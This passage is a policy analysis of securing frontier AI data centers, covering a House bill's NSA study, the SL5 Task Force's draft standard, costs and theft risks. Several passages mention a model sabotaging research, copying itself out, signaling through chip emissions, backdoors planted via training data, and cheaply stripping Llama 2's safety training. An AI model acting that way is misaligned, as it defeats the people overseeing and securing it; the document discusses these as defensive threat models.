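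The House bill covers any developer's AI if the NSA director believes its theft would pose a grave threat to national security. The bill's examples include models that match human experts in cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI research. OpenAI's Astra would be an obvious candidate.

The bill defines theft more broadly than RAND's report on model weights did. Its definition includes stealing know-how, picking up signals that leak from hardware, and misusing a public interface to copy a model. The NSA would identify weak points at data centers and laboratories and work out which stolen components or ideas would help a rival most.

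The NSA would also have to answer two questions directly relevant to government-grade data centers. One is whether some levels of security are impossible without substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing the AI. RAND and Aschenbrenner both thought this was true of security against the most capable attackers, but an NSA finding would carry more weight because the agency could draw on classified evidence.

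The other is how that involvement would work. Here the NSA would describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build advanced AI in "a highly secure governmental environment". The description would have to cover at least:

- cybersecurity and the protection of weights
- vetting of staff, including decisions on security clearances
- control of access to the site
- counterintelligence
- plans for emergencies

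This is close to the feasibility study that Nevo proposed two months later, but less practical. The House bill's list omits construction requirements, a check on existing facilities, cost, location and ownership, though the NSA could add them because the list is a minimum. The study would still be cheap compared with any building, and Congress could use it to decide whether to fund the larger proposals.

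To avoid the appearance of regulation, the sponsors wrote into the bill that its question about government involvement does not authorize any regulatory or enforcement action. The NSA would interview experts, visit AI facilities and work with a federally funded research center that has studied how to protect models from nation-states, probably RAND. The agency would publish a version of its final report and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex.

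For a while, the study seemed likely to become law as part of a larger bill. ClearanceJobs reported in September 2025 that the pending intelligence bill required a playbook, with a paragraph covering model weights, insiders and clearance decisions. The final act instead has a section called "Artificial Intelligence security guidance", which, by Carahsoft's account, requires the NSA to issue and update guidance against theft, sabotage and supply-chain attacks by foreign states. Carahsoft mentions no study of a government site, so Congress appears to have kept the advice for companies and dropped the study. The original bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, was still only a proposal in January 2026, when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected its copy.

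The change also seems to have left Congress without a timetable. The original bill would have required a first report from the NSA within 90 days and a final one within 270. If these deadlines had become law with the defense act, the final report would have been due in September 2026. Carahsoft's list of the intelligence act's deadlines does not include the guidance.

The guidance may exist without being public. The NSA's *News & Highlights* page for AI listed only one new item between the passage of the act and late July 2026. It was a joint statement by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and it warned about AI's effect on cyber risk in general. Because the guidance is meant for companies to use, it would have limited value if the NSA shared it with only a few of them.

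| Measure | Responsible | Due | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-security AI data centers | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | No date | Draft threat analysis in July 2026 |
| Voluntary framework for frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1, 2026 | None |
| Security framework for Pentagon AI | Defense secretary | No date; update to Congress by June 16, 2026 | Publication not required |
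| Estimates of the cost of ICD 705 compliance | Each intelligence agency | June 16, 2026 | Publication not required |
| AI security guidance | NSA | No date in Carahsoft's list | None on the NSA's AI news page by late July 2026 |
| AI Security Playbook and study of a government site | NSA | 270 days after enactment | Bill not enacted as of January 2026 |

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress began work on the next round of these laws in the spring of 2026. A Senate committee reported the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on May 20, and committees in both chambers reported their versions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on June 15. One proposal from a House Armed Services subcommittee would add at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near real-time monitoring, which would improve the cyber defenses of weapons but does not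 directly concern AI data centers.

The two annual bills are the obvious place for lawmakers to revive the study of a government site or to set a date for the section 1513 framework. The date would be easier to pass because Congress has already approved the framework.

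## The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of 2026

Congress appears to have dropped its planned study of a secure government site, but a private group, the SL5 Task Force, has drafted rules that AI companies could adopt on their own. It released version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. SL5 is the top level of RAND's scale. The draft's building rules come largely from ICD 705, the US standard for SCIFs, but the company itself decides what needs protection, clears the staff and approves the site, which the government does for a SCIF.

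### The Task Force and its aim

The Task Force began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart led it with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described a quiet effort of about 40 people. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues reported 100 people on the technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and staff from companies that rent out data center space. A separate group of industry security leaders advises on direction.

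The draft's acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA. They contributed as individuals and don't necessarily endorse the contents. The list shows that the big laboratories know the draft well, but it doesn't commit any of them to following it.

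The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a target of three to six months. Nevo wanted the government to develop this kind of option, whereas under the Task Force's plan the companies would hold it.

A SCIF can take one to two years to plan, build and accredit, and new security features in a chip also take years, so six months is too short for either. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that a company has to start long in advance, such as those involving buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce. It leaves out most of the ordinary security that an SL5 site would also need.

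Thiergart's 2025 talk explains many of the choices in the draft. She argued that several government practices would not work for AI companies because many of their technical staff are not US citizens, clearances take too long, strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would move to the desert to work next to a data center. She also thought there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States. She based these informal judgments on her dealings with the companies. She estimated that most frontier laboratories were then finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4.

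### What the standard is meant to protect

The standard is intended mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get more value from using a model for in-house research than from offering it to customers. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If they are right, a laboratory could cut its best model off from the internet and still profit from it.

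The draft assumes the same attackers as RAND's definition of SL5. It covers research know-how, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out, and it is meant to stop sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart explained the concern about sabotage in 2025, arguing that even if China caught up and had little left to steal, it would have a strong incentive to sabotage an American laboratory just as automated research was taking off, and the laboratory might never make up the lost weeks.

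The AI itself is another possible attacker, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for this, though many of the defenses against spies would also hinder a model. Thiergart does not think any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks it could delay its escape.

Under the draft, each company decides which models are "covered models", meaning those capable enough to need this protection. This is a large loophole, because a company could set the threshold above anything it has built and still truthfully say that it follows the standard.

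### A partial overlay on NIST SP 800-53

The NIST catalog leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular use. For example, one control requires entry vestibules at locations the organization chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of a protected area.

Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because the catalog is well tested, many companies already use it, and an overlay shows only what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation had recommended an overlay on the same catalog a month earlier. The foundation was also worried about checkpoints, the portable copies of a half-trained model that a company saves so it can restart after a failure. Version 0.1 has no separate rule for checkpoints, so a company would have to decide when a half-trained model becomes a covered one.

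A site could meet all 43 controls in the draft and still fall short of SL5. The full version will build on IL6, which covers information only up to Secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool, describes SL5 as IL6 with some different choices, some new controls and optional extras. RAND, however, wanted SL5 to match the protection of TS/SCI. The rules for computers would therefore start from a lower classification level than the rules for the building, and the new controls would have to make up the difference.

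The Task Force updated its web edition on June 4, 2026, apparently without substantive changes. In *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues still number it version 0.1, and it still has 43 controls. The wording of the Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, *Security Architecture Overview*, *Prevent Exfiltration* and *Open Questions* also matches the March draft.

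### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

A company would do its most sensitive work on an "SL5 network" with no connection to any outside network. The network can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, so engineers who refuse to move can still use it. Every computer on the network, and every desk from which someone can use it, must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to the rules adapted from ICD 705.

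Within this network, the covered models are kept in weight enclaves. Anything that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI models can use confined environments with few privileges to run experiments that humans have not fully reviewed.

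A link to the rest of the SL5 network carries code into the enclaves and results out, so Thiergart and colleagues use the term loosely when they call the enclaves air-gapped. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected attacker could not get the weights out in a reasonable time.

The control that imposes this limit requires companies to base it on the size of the model and the threat they expect, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The control contains no number or formula, and the Task Force lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

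A company could work out its own limit by dividing the smallest amount of data worth stealing by the time it wants the theft to take. For the 2 TB model in the earlier examples, if that amount is a quarter of a compressed four-bit copy, it comes to 125 GB. Making the theft take five years would mean limiting the outflow to 25 GB a year, which is about 6 kilobits, or roughly 130 words of text, a second. RAND's example of 5 percent a year would allow four times as much.

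The draft suggests ways to work within a low limit on outgoing data. A company can process results inside the enclave and send out only what people need, such as a model's answer without the long reasoning that led to it. It could also send out a short experiment plan written by a covered model, for less capable models outside to carry out. If the necessary output is not much smaller than the model, the limit does not work, and the company needs other controls.

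The limit applies only to network transfers. Larger ones must leave on encrypted physical media, and the draft does not limit how much can leave that way. The Task Force could hardly adopt RAND's monthly and per-disc limits, because a company with enclaves at two sites needs some way to move a model between them. As a result, someone with permission could carry a complete set of weights out of the building. Their safety would then depend on the encryption and on the people who approved the trip, at least one of whom must be a specially vetted custodian.

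The SL5 network also cannot serve the public. Thiergart had asked in 2025 whether a laboratory could keep running models at SL5 at all, and the draft allows this only for internal use. A company that sold access to a covered model would need a copy of the weights at an ordinary commercial site, which would defeat most of the purpose of securing them at SL5.

### Links between sites and shielding around racks

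Traffic between two sites on the SL5 network passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. The NSA recommends this "Rule of Two" so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The rule would help less if both makers relied on the same chip or software library. The devices must be certified to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

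Outside a Red Zone, cables carrying traffic from a weight enclave have to run through hardened conduit or carriers with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. The normal rules for SCIFs require this only for unencrypted traffic. Protecting cables this way is practical between neighboring buildings but not between Indiana and San Francisco. The draft doesn't make clear whether a result still counts as enclave traffic once it enters the wider network. If it does, a remote office at that distance is almost impossible.

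Racks that process covered models also need their own metal enclosures, on top of the shielding around the whole Red Zone. The draft calls for 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The enclosures are meant to stop spies outside and to keep a model from signaling to a hidden receiver by varying the chips' emissions. The Task Force has not decided whether every rack needs the full specification, which matters a lot at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

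### Accelerators that do not trust their host

An AI accelerator, such as a GPU, normally sits in a server whose main processor controls it. An attacker who takes over that server, called the host, can often access the accelerator's memory. The draft requires accelerators that protect data even when the host is compromised.

The accelerator would receive encrypted data, block the host from its memory, and then decrypt and process the data. It would encrypt the result before restoring the host's access. It would keep its keys in a part of the chip that the host can't read, encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, and prove its identity and what software it was running before exchanging data with them. It would also resist physical attack, and might erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

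According to Thiergart and colleagues, no commercial chip does all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking still depend on a secure area in the host's processor, so the accelerator is not really independent. The makers' security guarantees also exclude physical attacks, such as a bribed technician using a probe.

Signed code leaves another gap, because an attacker might combine operations that are harmless individually. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory to a buffer, and another might return the buffer's contents as output. Running them in the right order would export the weights. The draft mentions two possible defenses. The chip's built-in software could allow only an approved sequence of operations, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the company could merge many small operations into a few large programs and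 verify that none of them leaks. The second approach needs no help from the chipmaker but is more work for the company.

Chipmakers have to include such features before they send a design to the factory, so a laboratory that wants them by 2028 has to negotiate early. The Task Force is not sure suitable chips will exist in time. Even if they do, they would accept any built-in software that the manufacturer had signed. A spy with access to the manufacturer's signing key could get around most of the other protections, and a laboratory could do little about it.

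For the rest of the supply chain, the draft mostly refers companies to NIST's existing guidance, which is easier to follow than RAND's SL5 rules but less demanding.

### One experiment, from code to result

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know what happens inside a covered model when it gives a false answer.

The researcher leaves their phone outside, passes through a vestibule with interlocking doors and sits down in a Red Zone, where another person with the right vetting has to be present. If the experiment needs a public dataset, the files stay in a separate staging area until automated screening has checked them for hidden attacks. The researcher can write the code at the desk and test it on a smaller, less sensitive model.

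Running the code on the covered model takes longer. After testing, the company signs the code. If the company counts the run as a sensitive operation, two people, including a custodian of the weights, have to approve it. The signed code then goes through the encryptors to the data center and into the enclave, where the accelerators check the signature before running the code.

Now suppose the researcher wants to see the model's internal activity, and the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. A thousand prompts of a thousand tokens would produce 3.2 TB of data, more than the 2 TB model itself. At RAND's example limit of 100 GB a year, sending it all out would take 32 years. So the code has to do the analysis inside the enclave and return a summary. A table of 10,000 numbers is about 40 kilobytes and would take 13 seconds to send.

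If the summary looks odd, the researcher can't explore the system directly to find out why. They have to change the code, have it tested and signed again, and wait for another run. Research on a model's internals tends to involve a lot of exploration, so this could be the hardest rule in the draft for researchers who do it. It would matter less for a long training run, which uses the same code for weeks.

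### What happens to ICD 705

The draft follows ICD 705 fairly closely on walls and alarms. It departs from it on who has authority:

| | SCIF rules | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Complete perimeter, with protected openings | The same, with no windows unless safety codes require them |
| Sound | Protection where people discuss secrets | Sound Group 3 or 4 for all Red Zones |
| Alarm response | 15 minutes, or 5 for material in the open with no outer layer of security | 15 minutes for locked-up material, 5 for material in the open |
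| TEMPEST | A government reviewer decides what the site needs | Radio shielding and power filtering for all Red Zones |
| Entry | One main entrance with an approved lock | Vestibules at every entrance and exit |
| What it protects | Compartmented intelligence | "SL5-protected information" |
| Who approves the site | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
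| Who may enter alone | People with the right clearance and a need to know | Nobody; two people with the top private vetting level must be present |

In Sound Group 3, people outside can hear loud speech faintly but not understand it. This level of soundproofing suits the offices on the network. In a server hall, it would matter mainly for the sound of the machines.

The draft's alarm rule is stricter than it looks, because a running rack can't be locked in a safe and a data center therefore always falls in the five-minute category. The draft also drops, perhaps by accident, ICD 705's longer limit for sites with an outer layer of security. It still defines both categories in terms of compartmented intelligence, which a commercial site doesn't have, so the wording needs fixing.

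The TEMPEST requirement would have the company shield everything without waiting for a government reviewer to say what is necessary. This is simple but may be wasteful, and the Task Force still lists the right TEMPEST classification as an open question. The draft bases these measures on a standard for laboratory tests of equipment, which would help a company measure leaks, but the company would need other guidance to design a building.

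The draft standard treats models as company secrets instead of classified information. This lets a laboratory protect its models without giving the government control over them, and still allows foreign researchers to take part. Trade secret law makes theft a crime, but a company cannot invoke the classification rules that bind people with security clearances. Management can also remove a model from the list of protected secrets whenever the restrictions become too expensive.

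The draft has a company officer approve the site in place of an accrediting official. A chief security officer answers to the executives who want the site open, which makes it harder to refuse approval. Letting the site security manager approve the site is worse, because that person may be certifying their own work. The draft also has no equivalent of ICD 705's independent signature on waivers, and other organizations would have no duty to accept the approval.

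SL5 Task Force members admit they don't know whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An outside inspector with the power to refuse certification would resolve much of this doubt without a change in the law, and it is strange that the draft doesn't require one.

The draft refers only to "the organization", so it is also unclear whether the officer at New Carlisle would work for Amazon or Anthropic, and thus which company would approve the site and vet the technicians.

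**Private vetting in place of clearances.** The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the government uses for clearances. The checks and obligations then increase with the level:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept monitoring, which consists mainly of periodic criminal checks and account audits.
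- At SenL-3 they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At SenL-4 the company interviews them and their references, and they give notice of travel.
- SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving.

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

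Thiergart and colleagues consider this the best that private companies can do, and they doubt it is enough. An employer can use only records it may lawfully see, which excludes what intelligence agencies know about foreign recruitment. Lying to the government on an SF-86 is a federal crime, while lying to an employer usually leads only to dismissal. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where much of the industry works, may restrict the monitoring. The Task Force also hasn't yet agreed on how to screen noncitizens to an equivalent standard, although accommodating them was one reason for avoiding clearances. It suggests that companies may eventually need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

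The levels also have a practical flaw. Every desk on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may be in a Red Zone without an escort. A laboratory with several hundred researchers would therefore have to vet all of them as custodians of the weights, or assign SenL-5 staff to escort the others all day. If nearly everyone is SenL-5, the lower levels do little to limit access. Every repair would also need vetted or escorted technicians. A later version could fix this by allowing researchers with a lower level into the offices without an escort, but not into the server halls.

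The draft adopts only "an applicable subset" of ICD 705 and does not list what belongs in it. The choice depends on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, misbehaving AI and stolen know-how. The draft's own threat model includes all of these, so the larger subset seems to apply. But a company could choose the smaller one and still claim to follow the standard.

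The Task Force is working on a separate document, AI705, that may settle this. The agenda for the July workshop at NIST describes it as an overlay on ICD 705 for work areas and for protection against emanations.

### Incoming data

Foreign spies could also attack a laboratory through the data it takes in. They might plant text on the web that instills a hidden behavior in a model during training, or a file that causes a model to leak information when the model reads it. The draft treats such material as malicious code. It requires that all outside data stay in a physically separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and that people review what the tools flag.

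Thiergart and colleagues state that the best current tools for detecting attacks in training data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Human review doesn't solve this, because reviewers mostly see what the tools have already caught. The draft standard would have companies fund research on detection, keep samples of attacks, and record which version of the tools checked each piece of data so that they can scan it again later. If a later scan finds an attack in data the model has already trained on, the company may have to repeat part of the training.

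For now, a company could implement everything in the draft and still end up with a model that has a backdoor planted through its training data. The enclave would make it harder for that model to send anything out, but would do little to stop it from covertly sabotaging research inside.

### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave must be in "a single physical facility", and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. This conflicts with how companies such as Microsoft now train one model across distant data centers.

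In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and combine their updates every few seconds. For a 2 TB model, one uncompressed update can be about as large as the model. Sending each update would take years under an output limit strict enough to prevent theft, but a courier could deliver it on a storage drive in a day. The draft therefore suggests, as a speculative option, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. This might work if each site can do a lot of useful training between deliveries, but it would be a very different way to train a frontier model.

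How much this rule limits a company depends on what counts as a facility. If a whole campus counts, a company could train on about a gigawatt at New Carlisle. If only a single building counts, the company would have about 58 megawatts on average, because the campus has 18 buildings. Even the whole campus falls far short of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic expected a training run to need in 2028. The draft mentions protected cables between buildings, which suggests that a campus might count, but a rule this important needs a clear definition of the term.

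The Task Force is open to relaxing the ban if someone can show that long-distance links are safe, but it doubts that even several encryptors in a row would keep out a leading state. If the ban stays, laboratories have a strong reason to build one enormous site, which would be easier for an enemy to find and attack.

### Outside comment and adoption

Few outsiders have commented on the draft in detail. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based on input from 21 experts, shares the draft's premise that the size of the weights makes them easier to defend. But IAPS would start a new standard with the best current practice and tighten it in phases, while the Task Force started with the measures that take longest. Both approaches are reasonable, and a company could follow both at once, but the Task Force's gives it little to put in place this month.

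RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an alternative design for SL5. These data centers would only run finished models. They would use one-way data links, strictly separated parts and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now thinks companies could build this version with proven technology. The drawbacks are fixed software, limited connections and very little physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security work, emergency response and pilots. It would be more suitable for an agency that wants to use a model than for a laboratory that wants to do research on one. A laboratory could use both designs by training a model in an enclave and then moving it to a RAND-style site for government users.

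Others object to leaving security decisions with companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) argued that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility. The draft leaves it a private business decision, in which each company chooses whether to adopt the standard, which models to cover and whether it has complied, and pays the full cost.

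No frontier developer appears to have publicly adopted the standard. Anthropic, whose staff contributed to the draft, still commits only to its existing protections.

Some laboratories are helping with trials, however. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated recruiting page from a training program for AI safety researchers, describes mock SL5 data centers that the task force is prototyping in coordination with frontier laboratories. The task force also plans to build a prototype with them "this year". The work would include physical tests of components, simple custom hardware, and measurements of researchers' productivity behind an air gap. The task force now calls itself an AI security technology lab, with Thiergart as its chief executive. It plans to publish AI705, write the next version of the standard, and work with NIST and the laboratories on voluntary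 industry standards.

The same page says the technology will be needed within one to two years. The Task Force's own target is 2028 or 2029, so even if it meets that target, the first SL5 sites may open after the models they are supposed to protect already exist.

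## Cost, delay and what a secure building cannot stop

Every proposal assumes that SCIF-like protection is worth the money for a site full of AI chips. Published figures suggest that a secure building would add modestly to the cost of a frontier site. Delay could cost more, and the building would not prevent some of the most likely ways of losing a model's secrets.

### The price of the building

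Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of building a whole AI data center to SCIF standards, but prices for ordinary SCIFs are public. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Plante Moran, gives about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that costs frequently pass $500. The Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) is less helpful because its unit costs for military construction leave out cybersecurity, the installation of intrusion alarms and any protection against terrorism beyond the minimum.

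The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the cost of an ordinary office building and adds a percentage for each feature. For a secure area of more than 50,000 square feet in the United States, construction adds 70 percent without radio shielding, or 140 percent with it. Security labor, such as watching the construction workers, adds another 80 to 130 percent, for a total premium of 150 to 270 percent. The guidance expired in 2014, so these percentages may not match current practice.

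OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful test case because its floor area is public. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* describes eight buildings with a total of about four million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which implies about $36 billion for this site. Lockwood lists one of the first two buildings at $292 million plus $140 million for fit-out, or about $900 per square foot.

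The calculation below assumes that all four million square feet would be inside the secure perimeter.

| Method | Added cost per square foot | Added cost for the site | Share of $36 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps percentages, applied to its 2012 sample office cost of $252 | $380 to $680 | $1.5 to $2.7 billion | 4 to 8% |
| Current SCIF prices, counted entirely as an extra | $500 to $1,000 | $2 to $4 billion | 6 to 11% |
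| Army Corps percentages, applied to Abilene's building cost | $1,340 to $2,420 | $5.4 to $9.7 billion | 15 to 27% |

The last row is probably too high because some of the cost of a data center building goes to power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, which doesn't cost more behind a secure wall. The first row is probably too low because it uses 2012 prices. A premium of $2 billion to $5 billion, or roughly 6 to 14 percent, seems most plausible.

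The NSA's data center in Utah offers a rough check. It cost $1.4 billion without its computers and covers just over a million square feet, according to The Register's *NSA data centre launch delayed as power surges 'melt metal, zap racks'* (2013). A site as big as Abilene would cost $5.6 billion if scaled up by floor area, or $26 billion if scaled up by power. The second figure is higher because the Utah site draws only about 65 megawatts. Vermont Public's *NSA Says It Has Mitigated Meltdowns At Utah Data Farm* (2013) reports that 100,000 square feet there held computers. The premium for a SCIF depends mostly on floor area, so AI companies have an advantage because they fit far more computing into each square foot.

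Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers, at every level from unclassified to Top Secret. This is the closest thing to an announced price for classified AI computing, and it works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. That looks ordinary next to Epoch AI's typical figures of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power and $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. But Amazon doesn't say how much of the capacity will be classified, and the secure part could cost considerably more than the average.

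These figures cover only the secure building, which is one part of SL5. They leave out trusted chips, armed guards, metal enclosures around racks and the work that researchers lose to stricter rules. Ladish (2024) guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, but he called the estimate poorly calibrated. If he is even roughly right, the building is a small part of the cost of SL5.

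### The price of waiting

Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware accounts for about two thirds of a frontier site's cost. At Abilene, that would be about $25 billion. If the hardware is useful for four years, each month it sits idle wastes about $500 million. A year's wait for accreditation would cost about $6 billion, more than the likely extra cost of a secure building. A company could avoid much of this loss by ordering its chips later, but it would still fall behind competitors that didn't wait.

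Published times for accreditation vary widely. Adamo Security's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project*, a builder's guide, puts the last stage alone at a few weeks to a few years. Bryan Construction, another builder, describes a normal process of 18 to 24 months and advertises design and construction in as little as four to six months. Both firms sell secure construction, and the projects they describe are much smaller than a frontier AI data center.

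Sarah Pearson works at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. In Fast Company's *The missing key for defense innovation?*, she complains that a company's model is already obsolete if its clearance takes 18 months. A delay that long would also leave a data center behind. If a site matched the record for computing capacity and then waited 18 months to open, it would have about a sixth of the new record capacity at the current rate of growth.

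The NSA and the Army Corps broke ground on the Utah site in January 2011, according to the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), and planned to open the first of four units in October 2012. Ten electrical failures in 13 months destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year. Army engineers found that the builders had skipped normal quality controls to save time, so the security rules don't seem to have caused the delay. The site took about 33 months from groundbreaking to its first servers. Epoch AI finds that commercial sites take between 12 and 43 months from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt, about 15 times the Utah site's power.

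There are several ways to shorten the wait:

- **Overlap.** Epoch AI, in its notes on how fast data centers are built, assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and working computers. An accrediting official who inspected the walls during those months might add no delay at all.
- **Interim approval.** Adamo Security explains that a SCIF can start work on an interim accreditation while the final decision is pending.
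- **One building at a time.** A campus that opens in stages could seek accreditation in stages, so that only the newest building waits.
- **A faster process.** MeriTalk reports that the Defense Innovation Unit's Bridge Program, which Pearson leads, aims to make classified space available within "months – not years" and to halve the time for cybersecurity approval.

These are good answers for a new site with a willing government sponsor. They are less useful to a company without a sponsor, and the Bridge Program is setting up shared workspaces for small contractors rather than data centers. A company with a new site and a sponsor might also recover some time through the faster permits that Datta and Fist proposed.

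A secure building can also last through several generations of chips, which spreads its cost over many years, but its tenants may not stay that long. Data Center Dynamics reports an early plan for Abilene in which Oracle would lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI later dropped plans to expand there, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt project. Such changes are difficult for SCIFs. The Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* (2024), a study by a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that transferring a SCIF to a new owner requires costly rewiring or complete reconstruction.

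The board also called ICD 705 outdated. It argued that the standard imposes rigid, expensive specifications that may be neither necessary nor effective, and doesn't account for what adversaries can now do. It wanted a new standard under which each site would choose measures based on its own risks and continuously monitor whether they work. An AI company that copied ICD 705 exactly could therefore pay for unnecessary measures and still lack protection it needs.

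### Would SL5 keep a state out?

One advocate of SL5 estimates an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. A critic with a background in formal security work replies that nobody can promise that for a file in constant use.

Part of this disagreement is about the words "top priority". The advocate means one of the three most important cyber operations of the year, which is close to RAND's definition. The critic first took it to mean one of the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state, alongside its own survival. But even on the narrower definition the critic thought two years of protection was too much to expect, for three reasons:

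- RAND's measures leave out some standard techniques of espionage.
- No company would accept the rules on isolation and supply chains.
- Organizations that ask for high security usually balk at the price, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent.

The complaint about missing techniques is hard to assess without a list of them, since RAND's 38 attack vectors already range from bribery to military takeover. The prediction about weak substitutes has more support. Anthropic turned its SL4 commitment into a recommendation, Google DeepMind allows itself to proceed below its recommended level, and a company could follow the SL5 draft without ever deciding that the draft covers any of its models. This flexibility makes a site with all the measures in place less likely to exist, but it doesn't prove that such a site would fail.

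The advocate's figure is also less reassuring when several companies are at risk. If five developers each had a 90 percent chance of keeping their weights from being stolen for two years, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all five succeeded would be 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 33 percent. A thief may need only one frontier model. Ladish makes a similar argument for putting the work in fewer places, though that would revive the worry about concentrated power. But a state can run only a handful of top-priority operations at once, so it might not attack all five with full force.

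States have a long record of stealing well-guarded information. Ladish cites China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion. The attackers got in through some of the less secure of the many companies that worked on the aircraft. He also cites the theft of 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which held completed SF-86 questionnaires. These list debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a spy can use for blackmail. An AI company that used the SL5 draft's private version of the questionnaire would create a similar target.

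As far as is publicly known, neither theft required entering an accredited facility, so the thefts are better evidence about weak suppliers and badly protected records than about SCIFs. But isolation has failed too. In 2008 an infected USB drive carried a worm onto classified US military networks. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a clearance, took a large collection of secret documents out of the agency in 2013.

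Isolation should protect weights better from theft than from sabotage, because a thief has to get in and then get terabytes of weights out, whereas Stuxnet only had to get in and break something. Isolation would not have stopped Snowden, whose job gave him access, so the rules on working in pairs and inspecting removable media matter as much as the air gap.

In 2026, GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, categorized security violations at contractors that hold classified information. Almost 59 percent were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Improper storage made up 11.5 percent and physical loss 6.3 percent. These figures count minor and serious violations equally and omit thefts that nobody noticed. Still, they suggest that a site with excellent physical security can lose information mainly because someone put a file in the wrong place.

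It may therefore make sense to plan for a theft as well. The critic would rather work on limiting the harm after a theft than on persuading companies to adopt measures that the critic thinks would practically shut them down. Planning for theft is a reasonable addition to SL5 but a poor replacement for it, because nobody can recall stolen weights. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model with published weights, for a few hundred dollars, so a developer can't count on a model's refusals to prevent misuse by a thief.

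### A site that cannot serve the public

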